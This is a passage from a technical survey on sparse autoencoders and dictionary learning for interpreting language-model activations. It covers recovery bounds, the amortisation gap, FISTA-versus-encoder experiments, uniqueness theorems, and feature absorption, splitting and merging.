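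Adding an offset and a ReLU does not remove the quadratic growth either. Garg and colleagues proved this for features that are either on or off. If the ReLU's output is always higher when the feature is on, then so is the inner product that goes into it, and a fixed cutoff on the inner product would work just as well. This argument doesn't directly cover TopK, whose cutoff depends on the input.

A ReLU can still greatly reduce the average error. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single dimension. A linear decoder can explain at most half of each feature's variance. When the features are rare, a ReLU decoder explains almost all of it, because the two are almost never active together.

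The bounds describe how the required dimension grows, and they provide little guidance at the size of many SAEs. For k = 40, n = 4,096 and ε = 0.5, the random construction needs about 213,000 dimensions, although 4,096 would be enough to give every feature its own. The lower bound for strengths applies only if n exceeds 5k³/ε², which is 1.28 million here. The lower bound for on-off features does apply, because k is below √n, but its constant is unspecified. For the earlier example with a million features and k = 100, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that linear readout needs a width of about 20,000 and nonlinear recovery needs 920, again with the unknown constants set to 1.

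Most of the gap also disappears for typical inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers one fixed set of active features and random directions drawn independently of the strengths. If the activation contains no error, all readings are within ε of the true strengths with probability at least 1 − p when

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/p).

The required width grows only as k log n. At width 768 with 4,096 features, the formula guarantees that a cutoff of 0.5 separates seven active features of strength 1 from all the others with 99% probability. Typical-case estimates for the same width and number of features were about 46 active features for OMP and 180 for basis pursuit. The required width also depends on the ratio of strengths. If the strongest feature has strength 1, ε must be below half the weakest strength, so halving the weakest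 strength quadruples the required width.

### Overlapping directions with separate readouts

Linear readout only requires each readout vector to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. The feature directions themselves don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues constructed dictionaries in which every pair of features overlaps strongly and a linear readout still works.

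A slightly simplified version starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ and adds two extra dimensions. Each feature direction is cᵢ plus 3 units along the first extra dimension, and each readout vector is cᵢ plus 3 units along the second. Any two feature directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two readout vectors, while the cosine between a feature's direction and its readout vector is only 0.1. But the extra dimensions add nothing to the inner product of a readout vector with any feature direction, so the readings are the same as if the directions were the original cᵢ.

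However, these readings are sensitive to errors in the activation. When the feature directions are scaled to length 1, the readout vectors need length 10, so an error can change a reading by up to ten times the error's length. Removing the second spare component from the readout vectors lowers this factor to about 3.2, the same as for the isolated pair with cosine 0.9. Garg and colleagues proved that such arrangements require long vectors. If the directions and readout vectors all have length close to 1 and ε is small, each readout vector must nearly align with its own feature, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

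An SAE can use this kind of readout only if its probes can differ from its dictionary directions, as in the SAEs of Gao and colleagues but not those of Cunningham and colleagues. Even when the probes can differ, training may not find such a readout. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, with 16 features active at a time. All the SAEs performed well when the feature directions were independent. When every direction contained a large shared component, so that pairs of directions had an expected cosine of about 0.9, standard designs became unstable, and in some runs more than 95% of the dictionary went unused. The shared component is much like the first spare dimension above, so a suitable linear readout could have excluded it.

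### The amortisation gap

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) defines the amortisation gap as the difference between the best sparse code that an SAE encoder can predict and the best one that an unrestricted method could find. The encoder is called "amortised" because the work of solving the problem is done once, during training. The gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough to return the best code for every activation and has learned to do so in training (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026).

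O'Neill and colleagues proved that a ReLU encoder with one linear map cannot recover every code exactly if n exceeds d and two or more features can be active. When features i and j are both active, exact recovery would require the score for i to equal its true strength, so feature j could contribute nothing to it. Since this holds for every pair, the matrix of inner products between probes and directions would have to be diagonal, with no zeros on the diagonal. It would then have rank n, but its rank cannot exceed d.

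The triangle fits this result, since a ReLU encoder returned the right code there for one active feature but not for two.

The theorem is about recovering exact strengths for every possible code. It doesn't rule out an encoder that is approximately right, one that is right on most inputs, or one with several layers. It also doesn't conflict with Makhzani and Frey's guarantee, which covers only the support. If TopK finds the right support, a least-squares refit can correct the strengths.

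O'Neill and colleagues gave several encoders the true dictionary in small artificial tests with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features. An encoder with a hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was nearly 10% higher than the SAE's, and solving for the code separately for each input did best. Nelson and colleagues also suspect that one nearly linear step is too weak, even when the dictionary is known. They cite work from 2010 in which a network needed a specialised recurrent design to imitate a sparse solver well.

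*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* derives upper and lower bounds on the error in an SAE's code. The upper bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and the number of active features. The lower bound comes from instability when codes pass through the decoder and encoder, so error can remain even if the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact.

When the dictionary is correct and the activation contains no error, the encoder's error on a true code equals the distance the code moves when it is decoded and encoded again. In the triangle, (2, 1, 0) becomes (1.5, 0, 0). A second round leaves this wrong code unchanged, which suggests that self-consistency alone cannot guarantee the right code. The paper proposes a training penalty that favours self-consistent codes and reports better recovery on artificial and real data.

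### Replacing the encoder but keeping the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary causes SAEs to fail. They generated artificial activations from random directions, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the training data, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the feature list, and in the out-of-distribution test it appeared only with features from the second half. Training inputs without feature 1 could include second-half features, so only their combinations with feature 1 were new in the test.

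They compared SAEs with FISTA, an accelerated version of the iterative soft thresholding solver for the lasso. FISTA used the true dictionary in one condition, used an SAE's dictionary in another, and learned its own in a third by alternating between solving for codes and updating directions. To score the codes, they matched each learned feature to a true one and averaged the correlations between the matched features' strengths. They also trained a simple classifier on the codes to predict whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5.

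With the true dictionary, FISTA's correlation on familiar combinations was at least 0.95 at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. On new combinations it was at least 0.83, and the classifier was right about 97% of the time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the out-of-distribution recovery near-perfect, which describes the accuracy better than the correlation. FISTA learns nothing from the training data when the dictionary is given, so the lower correlation can't be due to the combinations being unfamiliar. It may be partly due to the test set, where nearly half of the features never appear.

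The SAEs did much worse even on familiar combinations. With 100 features, 47 dimensions and 10 active features, the correlations of ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 training examples. With a learned dictionary, FISTA's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. On new combinations, the classifier reached 88% accuracy with FISTA's codes, 68% with the raw activations, and less than 68% with SAE codes.

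Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Correlations generally stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's code. FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 with a dictionary it learned itself. Most SAE directions had the right length but pointed the wrong way, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the dictionary is the main limit.

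TopK was an exception because its encoder was weaker than its dictionary. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and its dictionary allowed a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations, but only about half of the features its encoder selected were correct.

Another test indicates that a more flexible encoder can close the gap on combinations of features seen in training without learning to handle new ones. In an example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. The encoder then recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly, but when they activated a pair of features that had never occurred together in training, it assigned every activation to one of the familiar pairs. O'Neill and colleagues measured their improvements from a hidden layer on familiar kinds of input, so those results do not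 show that such encoders can handle new combinations.

### Scaling to 10,000 features and to language models

As the number of features grew, learning the dictionary became the main difficulty for FISTA too. With up to 500 features, its codes allowed 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for raw activations. At 10,000 features, FISTA's correlation fell to about 0.3 on familiar combinations and was only slightly lower on new ones. We would expect this if the dictionary was wrong but the solver didn't depend on which features had occurred together.

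SAEs had the same problem. With 5,000 features, 10 of them active, only about 3% of the features that the TopK SAE selected were correct. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 features, of which roughly one was correct. Using FISTA with these dictionaries helped little because the dictionaries were so poor.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues identify scalable dictionary learning as the main open problem. However, their scaling test used only 5,000 training examples regardless of the number of features, so it can't separate the effect of more features from that of fewer examples per feature. With 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appears in about five examples on average. When they increased the amount of data with 100 features, FISTA improved greatly.

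They also compared the methods on two language models using eight text classification datasets. For each method, they trained a simple classifier on the codes and tested it on new texts.

| Model | Dictionary directions | FISTA, learned dictionary | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. Its average advantage over raw activations was below 0.2 points on both models. These tests used familiar kinds of text and did not withhold any combinations of concepts, so they do not measure the failure found in the artificial data. Accuracy on one question can also be high when recovery is poor. In the artificial test with 10,000 features, a supervised linear readout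 still separated high and low strengths of feature 1 well, although its average correlation with the true strengths was below 0.1.

FISTA and the SAE differed in both dictionary and encoder, so the language model results can't determine which made the difference.

### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is to blame

Choi and colleagues repeated the replacement test with dictionaries of varying quality. They used width 768, an average of 60 active features, random directions and a million training examples. After training each SAE, they fixed its dictionary and solved for the codes again with FISTA.

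| SAE | True features | Dictionary cosine | Code correlation, encoder | Code correlation, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

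Replacing the encoder removed most of the error when the dictionary was nearly correct, but made almost no difference when the dictionary was poor. O'Neill and colleagues blamed the encoder in tests where the dictionary was known, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues blamed the dictionary in tests where most of the learned directions were wrong. The table is consistent with both findings, so neither conclusion holds for SAEs in general.

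The encoder may also be one reason the dictionary is poor. Training adjusts each direction using the encoder's codes, so if the encoder selects the wrong features, training also adjusts the directions wrongly. Replacing the encoder after training can't fix the dictionary. Choi and colleagues therefore solved for each input's code during training as well, and recovered nearly perfect dictionaries and codes in all 16 settings they tried, with up to 12,288 features.

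The improvement may not come from the solver alone, because their method also refits the strengths and penalises similar directions that are active together. But the result shows that a dictionary of this size can be learned when the directions are random and there is enough data. When features were equally common, each of the 12,288 appeared in about 4,900 examples, roughly a thousand times as many as in the largest test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

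On real activations, a more elaborate encoder does not always help. Vompa trained SAEs with 32 active features on the language model Qwen3-4B and the vision model CLIP, and compared a one-pass TopK encoder with two iterative encoders. One refines the TopK code by iterative hard thresholding, and the other uses matching pursuit. Vompa measured how much the model's prediction loss increased when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations.

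| Encoder | Increase in loss, CLIP | Increase in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 rounds | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative encoders at least halved the increase in loss. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit did too, but 16 rounds of hard thresholding made the increase larger. Vompa attributes the difference to the language model's very unequal feature strengths, which favour subtracting the strongest features first. Unequal strengths also weaken the guarantee for one-pass encoders. Lower loss means only that the reconstruction preserves more of what the model uses, so the selected features could still be wrong.

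O'Neill and colleagues found a different ranking on GPT-2 Small. They asked a language model to describe each learned feature and then predict from the description when the feature would be active, and they scored the feature by how well those predictions matched its activity. Features from an encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and an iterative method. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that poor training held back the iterative method. A feature can also score highly without being one that the network uses.

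The training objective may also cause recovery to fail. According to *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, sparse reconstruction can favour merging or splitting the true features even with unlimited data. When it does, neither a better encoder nor more examples would correct the dictionary.

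## When the dictionary itself must be learned

Compressed sensing assumes that the dictionary is already known. This is true for a medical scanner, whose engineers know how it mixes the signals it measures. But nobody designed the feature directions in a language model, so an SAE has to learn both the directions and the codes from the same activations. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with a better solver and found that it made almost no difference if the directions were wrong.

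Learning the dictionary may still be possible, because each activation supplies more numbers than it adds unknowns. At width 768 with 40 active features, an activation provides 768 numbers and adds 40 unknown strengths. A dictionary of 4,096 directions has about 3.1 million unknown entries, so after roughly 4,300 activations there are more numbers than unknowns. This count doesn't prove that only one dictionary fits.

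### When the activations allow only one dictionary

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that the condition for unique codes also makes the dictionary unique, given enough data. Suppose the activations contain no error, the spark of D exceeds 2k, and every group of k features is active together in at least k + 1 activations, with strengths drawn independently at random. Then, with probability 1, any dictionary with n columns that reproduces every activation using at most k features is the same as D, up to the order and scale of its columns.

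Suppose k = 1, so each text activates exactly one of two features, "December" and "snow", whose directions are perpendicular. Every activation then lies along one of two lines. A dictionary with two columns and one active feature per text must have a column along each line, so it recovers both directions. If any part of this set-up changes, other dictionaries can also fit the activations.

| Change to the example | Dictionaries that also fit |
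|---|---|
| Both features have the same direction, so the spark is 2 | One column along that direction, the other anywhere |
| No text activates "snow" | One column along "December", the other anywhere |
| Every text activates both features, and k = 2 | Any two non-parallel directions in the plane |
| Each text activates one feature, but the learner allows two | Any two non-parallel directions in the plane |
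| Texts mix the features, and the number of columns is unlimited | One column for each text |

For larger k, the proof compares subspaces instead of lines. The activations with a given support span a k-dimensional subspace. A rival dictionary has only finitely many possible supports, so with enough of these activations, at least k must share one. Those k activations span the original subspace, so the rival's k columns must span it too. After all the subspaces are matched this way, their intersections give the individual directions.

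Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a similar theorem in 2006, but they also assumed that the rival dictionary has spark above 2k and that its codes cover every support with exactly k active features. Hillar and Sommer removed both assumptions. Any method that reproduces the activations with n columns and sufficiently sparse codes therefore recovers the right dictionary.

The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle. The theorem requires about 6 × 10¹³ activations for 1,024 features with k = 5, and about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 features with k = 40.

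### Fewer combinations, noise and the wrong number of columns

Garfinkle and Hillar showed that the dictionary can be recovered from data containing far fewer combinations. They require that, for each feature, the observed supports containing it have no other feature in common. Suppose we arrange 4,096 features in a 64-by-64 grid and let each row and each column be a support, so k = 64. Each feature's row and column share only that feature, so 128 supports are enough to meet the requirement.

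The full spark condition can also be relaxed so that only the directions in the union of any two observed supports must be linearly independent. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six features in five dimensions. The first five directions are perpendicular, and the sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth. Those four directions are linearly dependent, so codes with two active features are not unique in general. But if the features are arranged in a ring and only neighbours are active together, the activations still determine the dictionary.

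However, the theorem requires more than (k − 1) × C(n, k) activations for each support, where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k features. In the grid example, that is over 10¹⁴³. The requirement is this large because the proof has to allow for a rival dictionary that spreads the activations over every possible support. Choi and colleagues recovered artificial dictionaries almost perfectly from a million examples.

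The theorem also covers noise. If a rival dictionary reproduces the true activations to within a small enough ε, each of its directions is within a fixed multiple of ε of a true one. The theorem can still guarantee recovery of some features if the learner uses too many columns. When each feature belongs to r of the supports, each surplus column lowers the number of features guaranteed to be recovered by r − 1. In the grid, r is 2, so 100 surplus columns still leave 3,996 features guaranteed. If r is 40, the guarantee ends after 105 surplus columns, and an SAE trained without knowing n could easily have thousands.

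A child feature that is active only when its parent is active violates both the condition on supports and the richness assumption of Nelson and colleagues.

### A unique answer that training can miss

These theorems concern dictionaries that reproduce the activations, but they don't guarantee that training will find one. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) treat SAEs and several related methods as one optimisation problem. As long as each column responds to a fixed set of features, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed, but it is not convex in both together. Training can therefore stop at a *partial minimum*, where changing either one alone no longer reduces the loss.

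Their simplest case has the same structure as December and snow, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and one active feature per text. Suppose the first column responds equally to both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the second column never activates. At strength 1, each text has a squared error of 0.5. No other decoder does better with this encoder, because (0.5, 0.5) is the average of the two activations. No small change to the encoder reduces the error with this decoder, and the second column gets no training signal. Only one dictionary is perfect for these data, but training has merged the two features.

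Tang and colleagues proved that such a partial minimum exists for every way of dividing the features among the columns that merges at least two features, provided some encoder can produce it. Restarting inactive columns can help training escape these minima, and it lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B.

The analysis approximates the loss by treating features as if they occurred one at a time. When each feature is active on a fraction 1/n of inputs, the bound on the approximation error equals the largest squared error on any input, so it is uninformative. The bound becomes useful only when the average number of active features is well below one, far below k = 40.

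Tang and colleagues also found SAEs with almost no reconstruction error whose directions matched none of the true ones. This can happen when the SAE has more columns than there are features and nothing limits how many are active. They propose *feature anchoring*, which ties some columns to known directions. On artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered 87.6% of the remaining features with anchoring, compared with 84.9% without it. To use anchoring on a language model, a researcher would first need some directions known to be correct.

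Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that every local minimum of the ℓ1 loss must meet, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The codes can take any nonnegative values instead of coming from an encoder. At a minimum, the directions of two sparse, independent features can be at any angle to each other, but those of two features that are never off at the same time cannot be closely aligned.

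Dorrell shows that the problem has an equivalent convex form, in which every local minimum is global, if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 columns for N activations. For 1,000 activations, this requires at least 500,500 columns. But at that width, the best solution gives each ray of data its own direction, so finding it would not separate features that occur together.

Dorrell also cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover extremely sparse features if no two directions have a positive inner product. The triangle of directions meets this condition. But at most 2d directions can meet it in d dimensions, so at width 768 the result covers at most 1,536 features.

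### Algorithms that provably find the dictionary

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee for more features than dimensions. The guarantee requires every overlap to be at most c/√d for some constant c. It then allows nearly as many active features as the best recovery methods do when the dictionary is known. The running time and the amount of data grow only logarithmically with the desired accuracy, and the algorithm tolerates Gaussian noise.

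The condition limits every pair of dictionary columns, so the algorithm has the same weakness as coherence, in that the single most similar pair determines c. In a random 768-by-4,096 dictionary, c is about 5.3, but one pair with cosine similarity 0.9 would raise it to about 25.

Barak, Kelner and Steurer replaced the limit on pairs with a spectral condition in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (2014). For any unit vector, the squared inner products with all the directions must sum to at most a constant σ. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, σ must be at least 5.3. A close pair adds little, since two directions contribute at most 2 to the sum however similar they are. A component shared by all the directions can add far more. If every direction had a cosine of 0.3 with one common vector, the sum for that vector would be about 369.

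Their method raises the inner product between a test vector and each activation to a high power, then averages over the activations. This average resembles the sum of the test vector's inner products with the true directions, each raised to the same power, which is large when the test vector is near one of those directions. When a constant fraction of the features is active, the average stays some distance from that sum no matter how much data there is, so the method must extract the directions despite considerable noise. It does this with *sum-of-squares* optimisation, which replaces a hard problem about polynomials with a convex one about matrices. The running time is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size but slower than exponentially. Sparser codes reduce it to polynomial time.

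Neither algorithm resembles SAE training. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved the first recovery guarantee for an SAE training algorithm, which they call *bias adaptation*. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to reduce the reconstruction error, while a separate rule controls how often each column activates. The rule lowers a column's offset if the column is active on more than a target fraction p of inputs, and raises it if the column is hardly ever active.

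The theorem assumes independent Gaussian directions. In its simplest form, every activation has exactly s active features, chosen uniformly at random and equal in strength, and s stays constant as n grows. Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every feature then has a column that closely matches it after a constant number of steps. The result requires the target p to lie in a suitable range and the SAE to have at least on the order of n/pˢ columns.

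That width grows very quickly with the number of active features. For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions with three active at a time, the largest allowed p is about 1/256, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The SAE then needs about 7 × 10¹⁰ columns. With 40 active features, the same formula gives more than 10⁷⁷ columns.

| Algorithm | Condition on directions | Active features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
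| Arora and colleagues | every overlap at most c/√d | close to the limit for a known dictionary | polynomial time |
| Sum of squares | bounded sum of squared inner products with any unit vector | up to a small constant fraction of n | quasipolynomial time |
| Bias adaptation | independent and Gaussian | a constant number | few steps, but an extremely wide SAE |

Unlike the version they analysed, the version Chen and colleagues use in practice divides the columns into groups with different target frequencies, because real features vary in how common they are. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 0.37% of this version's 66,000 columns had a match with cosine above 0.9 in another run, compared with 0.32% for TopK. The guarantee for artificial data therefore did not extend to agreement between runs on a real model.

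### Theorems for dictionaries of the wrong size

An SAE trained on a language model may have far fewer columns than the model has features, and the uniqueness theorems do not cover that case. Peng and colleagues used AI to help prove results that do, and verified them in Lean. They assume that every activation equals Dz exactly, where the code z is nonnegative with at most k active features and D satisfies the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for 2k features. They also assume that any rival dictionary satisfies the same lower bound.

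Their uniqueness theorem assumes that the codes are *rich*. This means that every group of k features is active together on some inputs, with strengths that vary too much to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Under this assumption, no dictionary can reproduce every activation with fewer than k active features per input, and any dictionary that reproduces them with the same n and k must be the true one with its columns reordered. A dictionary with fewer than n columns must use at least 2k active features on some input. For instance, merging "tree" and "sidewalk" into one column doesn't help, because describing a tree without a sidewalk takes another column.

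The proof links each true direction to the rival columns that reproduce it. Any group of up to 2k true directions is linearly independent, so it links to at least as many columns as it has directions. If the rival always used fewer than 2k active features, any k true directions would link to fewer than 2k columns. Peng and colleagues show from these two facts that each true direction could be paired with a different column, so the rival would need at least n columns.

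Peng and colleagues also proved a bound that depends on how many columns are missing instead of on k, and it holds for almost every choice of true directions. A rival dictionary with m columns, where m is still above d, must use at least 1 + (d − 1)(n − m)/n active features on some input. With d = 768, removing 10% of the columns raises this minimum to 78 active features, which is more than the first bound of 2k only if k is below 39.

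The *recovery principle* applies to smaller dictionaries that reproduce the activations only approximately. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all features except the m most common. Suppose a learned dictionary has m columns and at most k active features, and its average squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for such dictionaries. Then it recovers feature i whenever

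pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C depends on neither m nor n. One column points close to the feature's direction, and a threshold on that column's strength nearly always identifies when the feature is active. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover more of the common features.

The training inputs must also meet three conditions. Exactly k features are active on each input. Whenever one feature is active, any other is absent with at least some fixed probability. For each set of active features, the strengths are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, without gaps or sharp concentrations.

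The proof begins with a dictionary made of the m most common true directions, which has an error of at most k·T(m). A near-optimal dictionary must therefore have a small error too. Peng and colleagues show that if it accurately reproduces the activations from one true support, a single group of k learned columns spans almost the same subspace as the true directions in that support. Intersecting these groups leaves one column for each sufficiently common feature.

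The theorem guarantees recovery of few features. If pᵢ falls as 1/i², the number recovered grows at least as fast as √m, which is 64 for m = 4,096 columns before allowing for the constant C in the proof. With γ = 0.5, C exceeds 10²³ for k = 2 and 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for k = 40, so the theorem establishes a trend but guarantees nothing about an SAE of practical size. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction of the features than the theorem guarantees.

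### Parents and children

Regularity fails when a child is active only with its parent, because the parent is then never absent. Peng and colleagues proved a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children, in which each active parent appears with exactly one child. The condition is the same, except that T is now the total frequency of all families outside the ⌊m/3⌋ most common, since each family needs three columns.

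This theorem recovers when each feature is active, but not its direction. In the earlier example, "animal" had direction P and "dog" had direction Q, and a rival replaced Q with (P + Q)/√2. The rival gives "animal" the strength p − q, which is negative whenever "dog" is the stronger of the two. Nonnegative codes therefore rule it out if such texts occur. They do not rule out a direction that leans away from the parent. For any positive λ,

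pP + qQ = (p + λq)P + q(Q − λP),

and both strengths on the right are positive whenever p and q are. The two dictionaries activate "animal" and "dog" on exactly the same texts, so a researcher could identify the features correctly and still have the wrong direction for "dog".

### Which hypotheses SAE training meets

Only the guarantees for specific algorithms show that a procedure reaches the right dictionary. The other theorems assume that someone has already found a solution.

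| Result | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness theorems of Hillar and Sommer, Garfinkle and Hillar, and Peng and colleagues | any dictionary that reproduces the activations, exactly or within a small error |
| Recovery principle and its version for families | any dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the best |
| Tang and colleagues, Dorrell | points where training can stop, and properties of the best solution |
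| Arora and colleagues, sum of squares, bias adaptation | what a particular algorithm reaches |

Peng and colleagues think an SAE can, in practice, achieve a loss within a constant factor of the best. This becomes harder as the dictionary grows. When m reaches n, the best loss under their postulate is zero, so the SAE's loss must also be zero. In the noiseless artificial test by Nelson and colleagues, all the SAEs had the right number of columns and the right k, but only the one with the five-step encoder came close to zero error. Near-optimal loss may therefore require a better encoder than standard SAEs have. On a real model, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so researchers can't directly check whether an SAE's loss is within a constant factor of it.

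The learned dictionary must also satisfy the lower restricted isometry bound, which standard training does not enforce. A TopK SAE with a ReLU produces nonnegative codes with at most k active features, but the theorem requires k to match the true number of active features. That number is unknown and probably varies between texts.

A wrong k can make the learned directions much less accurate. Chen and colleagues generated data with 128 features in 42 dimensions, where half of the inputs had three active features and half had 20. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, a TopK SAE with k = 20 recovered 98.4% of the directions, while one with k = 30 recovered only 24.2%. With the threshold lowered to 0.8, the k = 30 SAE also recovered 98.4%, so most of its directions were tilted but not lost.

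Bias adaptation with several groups recovered every direction without being given k. But it recovered only 3.9% of them at the stricter threshold when its target frequencies did not suit the data, so it still needs target frequencies that cover the right range.

Setting k too low causes a different problem. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on simulated data with eight active features. When k was far too low, activation patterns persisted from small SAEs to larger ones much less often than directions did. So a direction that reappears at every size can still belong to a feature that the SAE activates on the wrong inputs.

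## How co-occurring features mislead sparse training

The learned directions can be wrong even when training reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data and the dictionary has one column for every feature. The loss is low when a sparse code gives an accurate reconstruction, and when features co-occur, wrong directions can achieve a lower loss than the true ones.

### A child that appears only with its parent

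Suppose "animal" and "dog" from the earlier example have perpendicular directions P and Q. A fraction p of texts activates "animal" alone, a fraction q activates both, and every strength is 1, so the activations are P and P + Q. If we replace Q with C = (P + Q)/√2, the direction halfway between P and Q, the dictionary {P, C} reproduces every activation exactly, just as the true dictionary {P, Q} does. The two differ only in how sparse their codes are.

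| | {P, Q} | {P, C} |
|---|---|---|
| Code when only "animal" is active | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code when both are active | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Average ℓ1 norm | p + 2q | p + 1.41q |
| Average number of active columns | p + 2q | p + q |
| Overlap between the columns | 0 | 0.71 |

The wrong dictionary, {P, C}, has sparser codes whenever q is above zero. For a TopK SAE with k = 2, the two dictionaries have equal error. With k = 1, the true dictionary has an average squared error of q, while {P, C} has none. A one-pass encoder can produce the wrong codes, because the probes P − Q and √2·Q return exactly the values in the table.

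This failure is called *absorption*. The parent's column does not activate when the child is present, and the child's column includes the parent's direction as well as its own. Dorrell gives the example of a column for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", which has its own column. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering the inputs on which it is active, and shows that neither implies the other in general. Under absorption, the parent's column has the right direction but misses every dog, while the child's column activates on exactly the right texts but has the wrong direction.

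The strengths don't have to be equal for this to happen. Suppose a text has the activation aP + bQ, and the child's column makes an angle φ with P. The exact code then has an ℓ1 norm of

a + b·tan(φ/2).

The ℓ1 norm equals a + b when the child's column is perpendicular to the parent's, and it falls as the angle φ between them shrinks. The child's column can keep tilting until the parent's strength, a − b/tan φ, reaches zero on some text. If "dog" is at most twice as strong as "animal", that happens at 63 degrees, where the child adds 38% less to the norm than at a right angle. Dorrell proved more generally that, at a minimum of the ℓ1 loss, no column can be active only when another is, unless their directions coincide.

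With only two columns, the combined direction loses its advantage if the second feature appears alone often enough. Suppose P represents "December", Q represents "snow", and a fraction r of texts activates only "snow". With nonnegative strengths, the dictionary {P, C} can only approximate Q, with a squared error of at least 0.5. With no offset and a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, {P, C} has a lower loss than {P, Q} only while r is below about 12% of q. With λ = 0.5, the limit is about 65% of q. With a third column, {P, Q, C} has a lower ℓ1 loss than {P, Q} at either weight, however often "snow" appears alone.

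### Splitting and merging

Suppose every text about an animal concerns either a dog or a cat, and the three features have perpendicular directions. Two columns, one for "animal plus dog" and one for "animal plus cat", reproduce everything with one active column per text and an ℓ1 norm of 1.41. The true dictionary needs three columns, with two active per text and a norm of 2. This is *splitting*, in which the parent feature (here, "animal") has no column of its own and its direction is spread among the children's columns. The two learned columns have a cosine of 0.5, although the true directions don't overlap. Dorrell treats absorption as a variant of splitting in which the parent's column remains as a category for "none of the other children".

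*Merging* occurs when one column represents several features. If "dog" and "animal" always appear together at equal strength, so that p = 0, the single column C reproduces every activation with a lower ℓ1 penalty than the true pair. This is true for any angle between the true directions, so the learned dictionary gives no information about their overlap.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* analyses a model in which absorption, unlike merging and splitting, arises as columns are selected one after another, because each selected column changes what remains to be explained. In the two-feature example, if the first column is P, a text about a dog leaves the residual Q, and the next column can be correct. If the first column is C, a text about another animal leaves 0.5P − 0.5Q, which is not the direction of any feature. Training runs can therefore end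 with different dictionaries depending on which column comes first. Absorption doesn't always require this sequence, though, since {P, C} has a lower ℓ1 loss than the true pair even when training fits both columns together.

### Hedging when a column is missing

If the SAE has fewer columns than there are features, the reconstruction error alone can tilt the directions. Suppose there is a single column for "animal" and "dog", and the encoder uses the same direction as its probe. The average squared error is smallest when the column tilts from P towards Q by an angle θ with

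tan 2θ = 2q/p.

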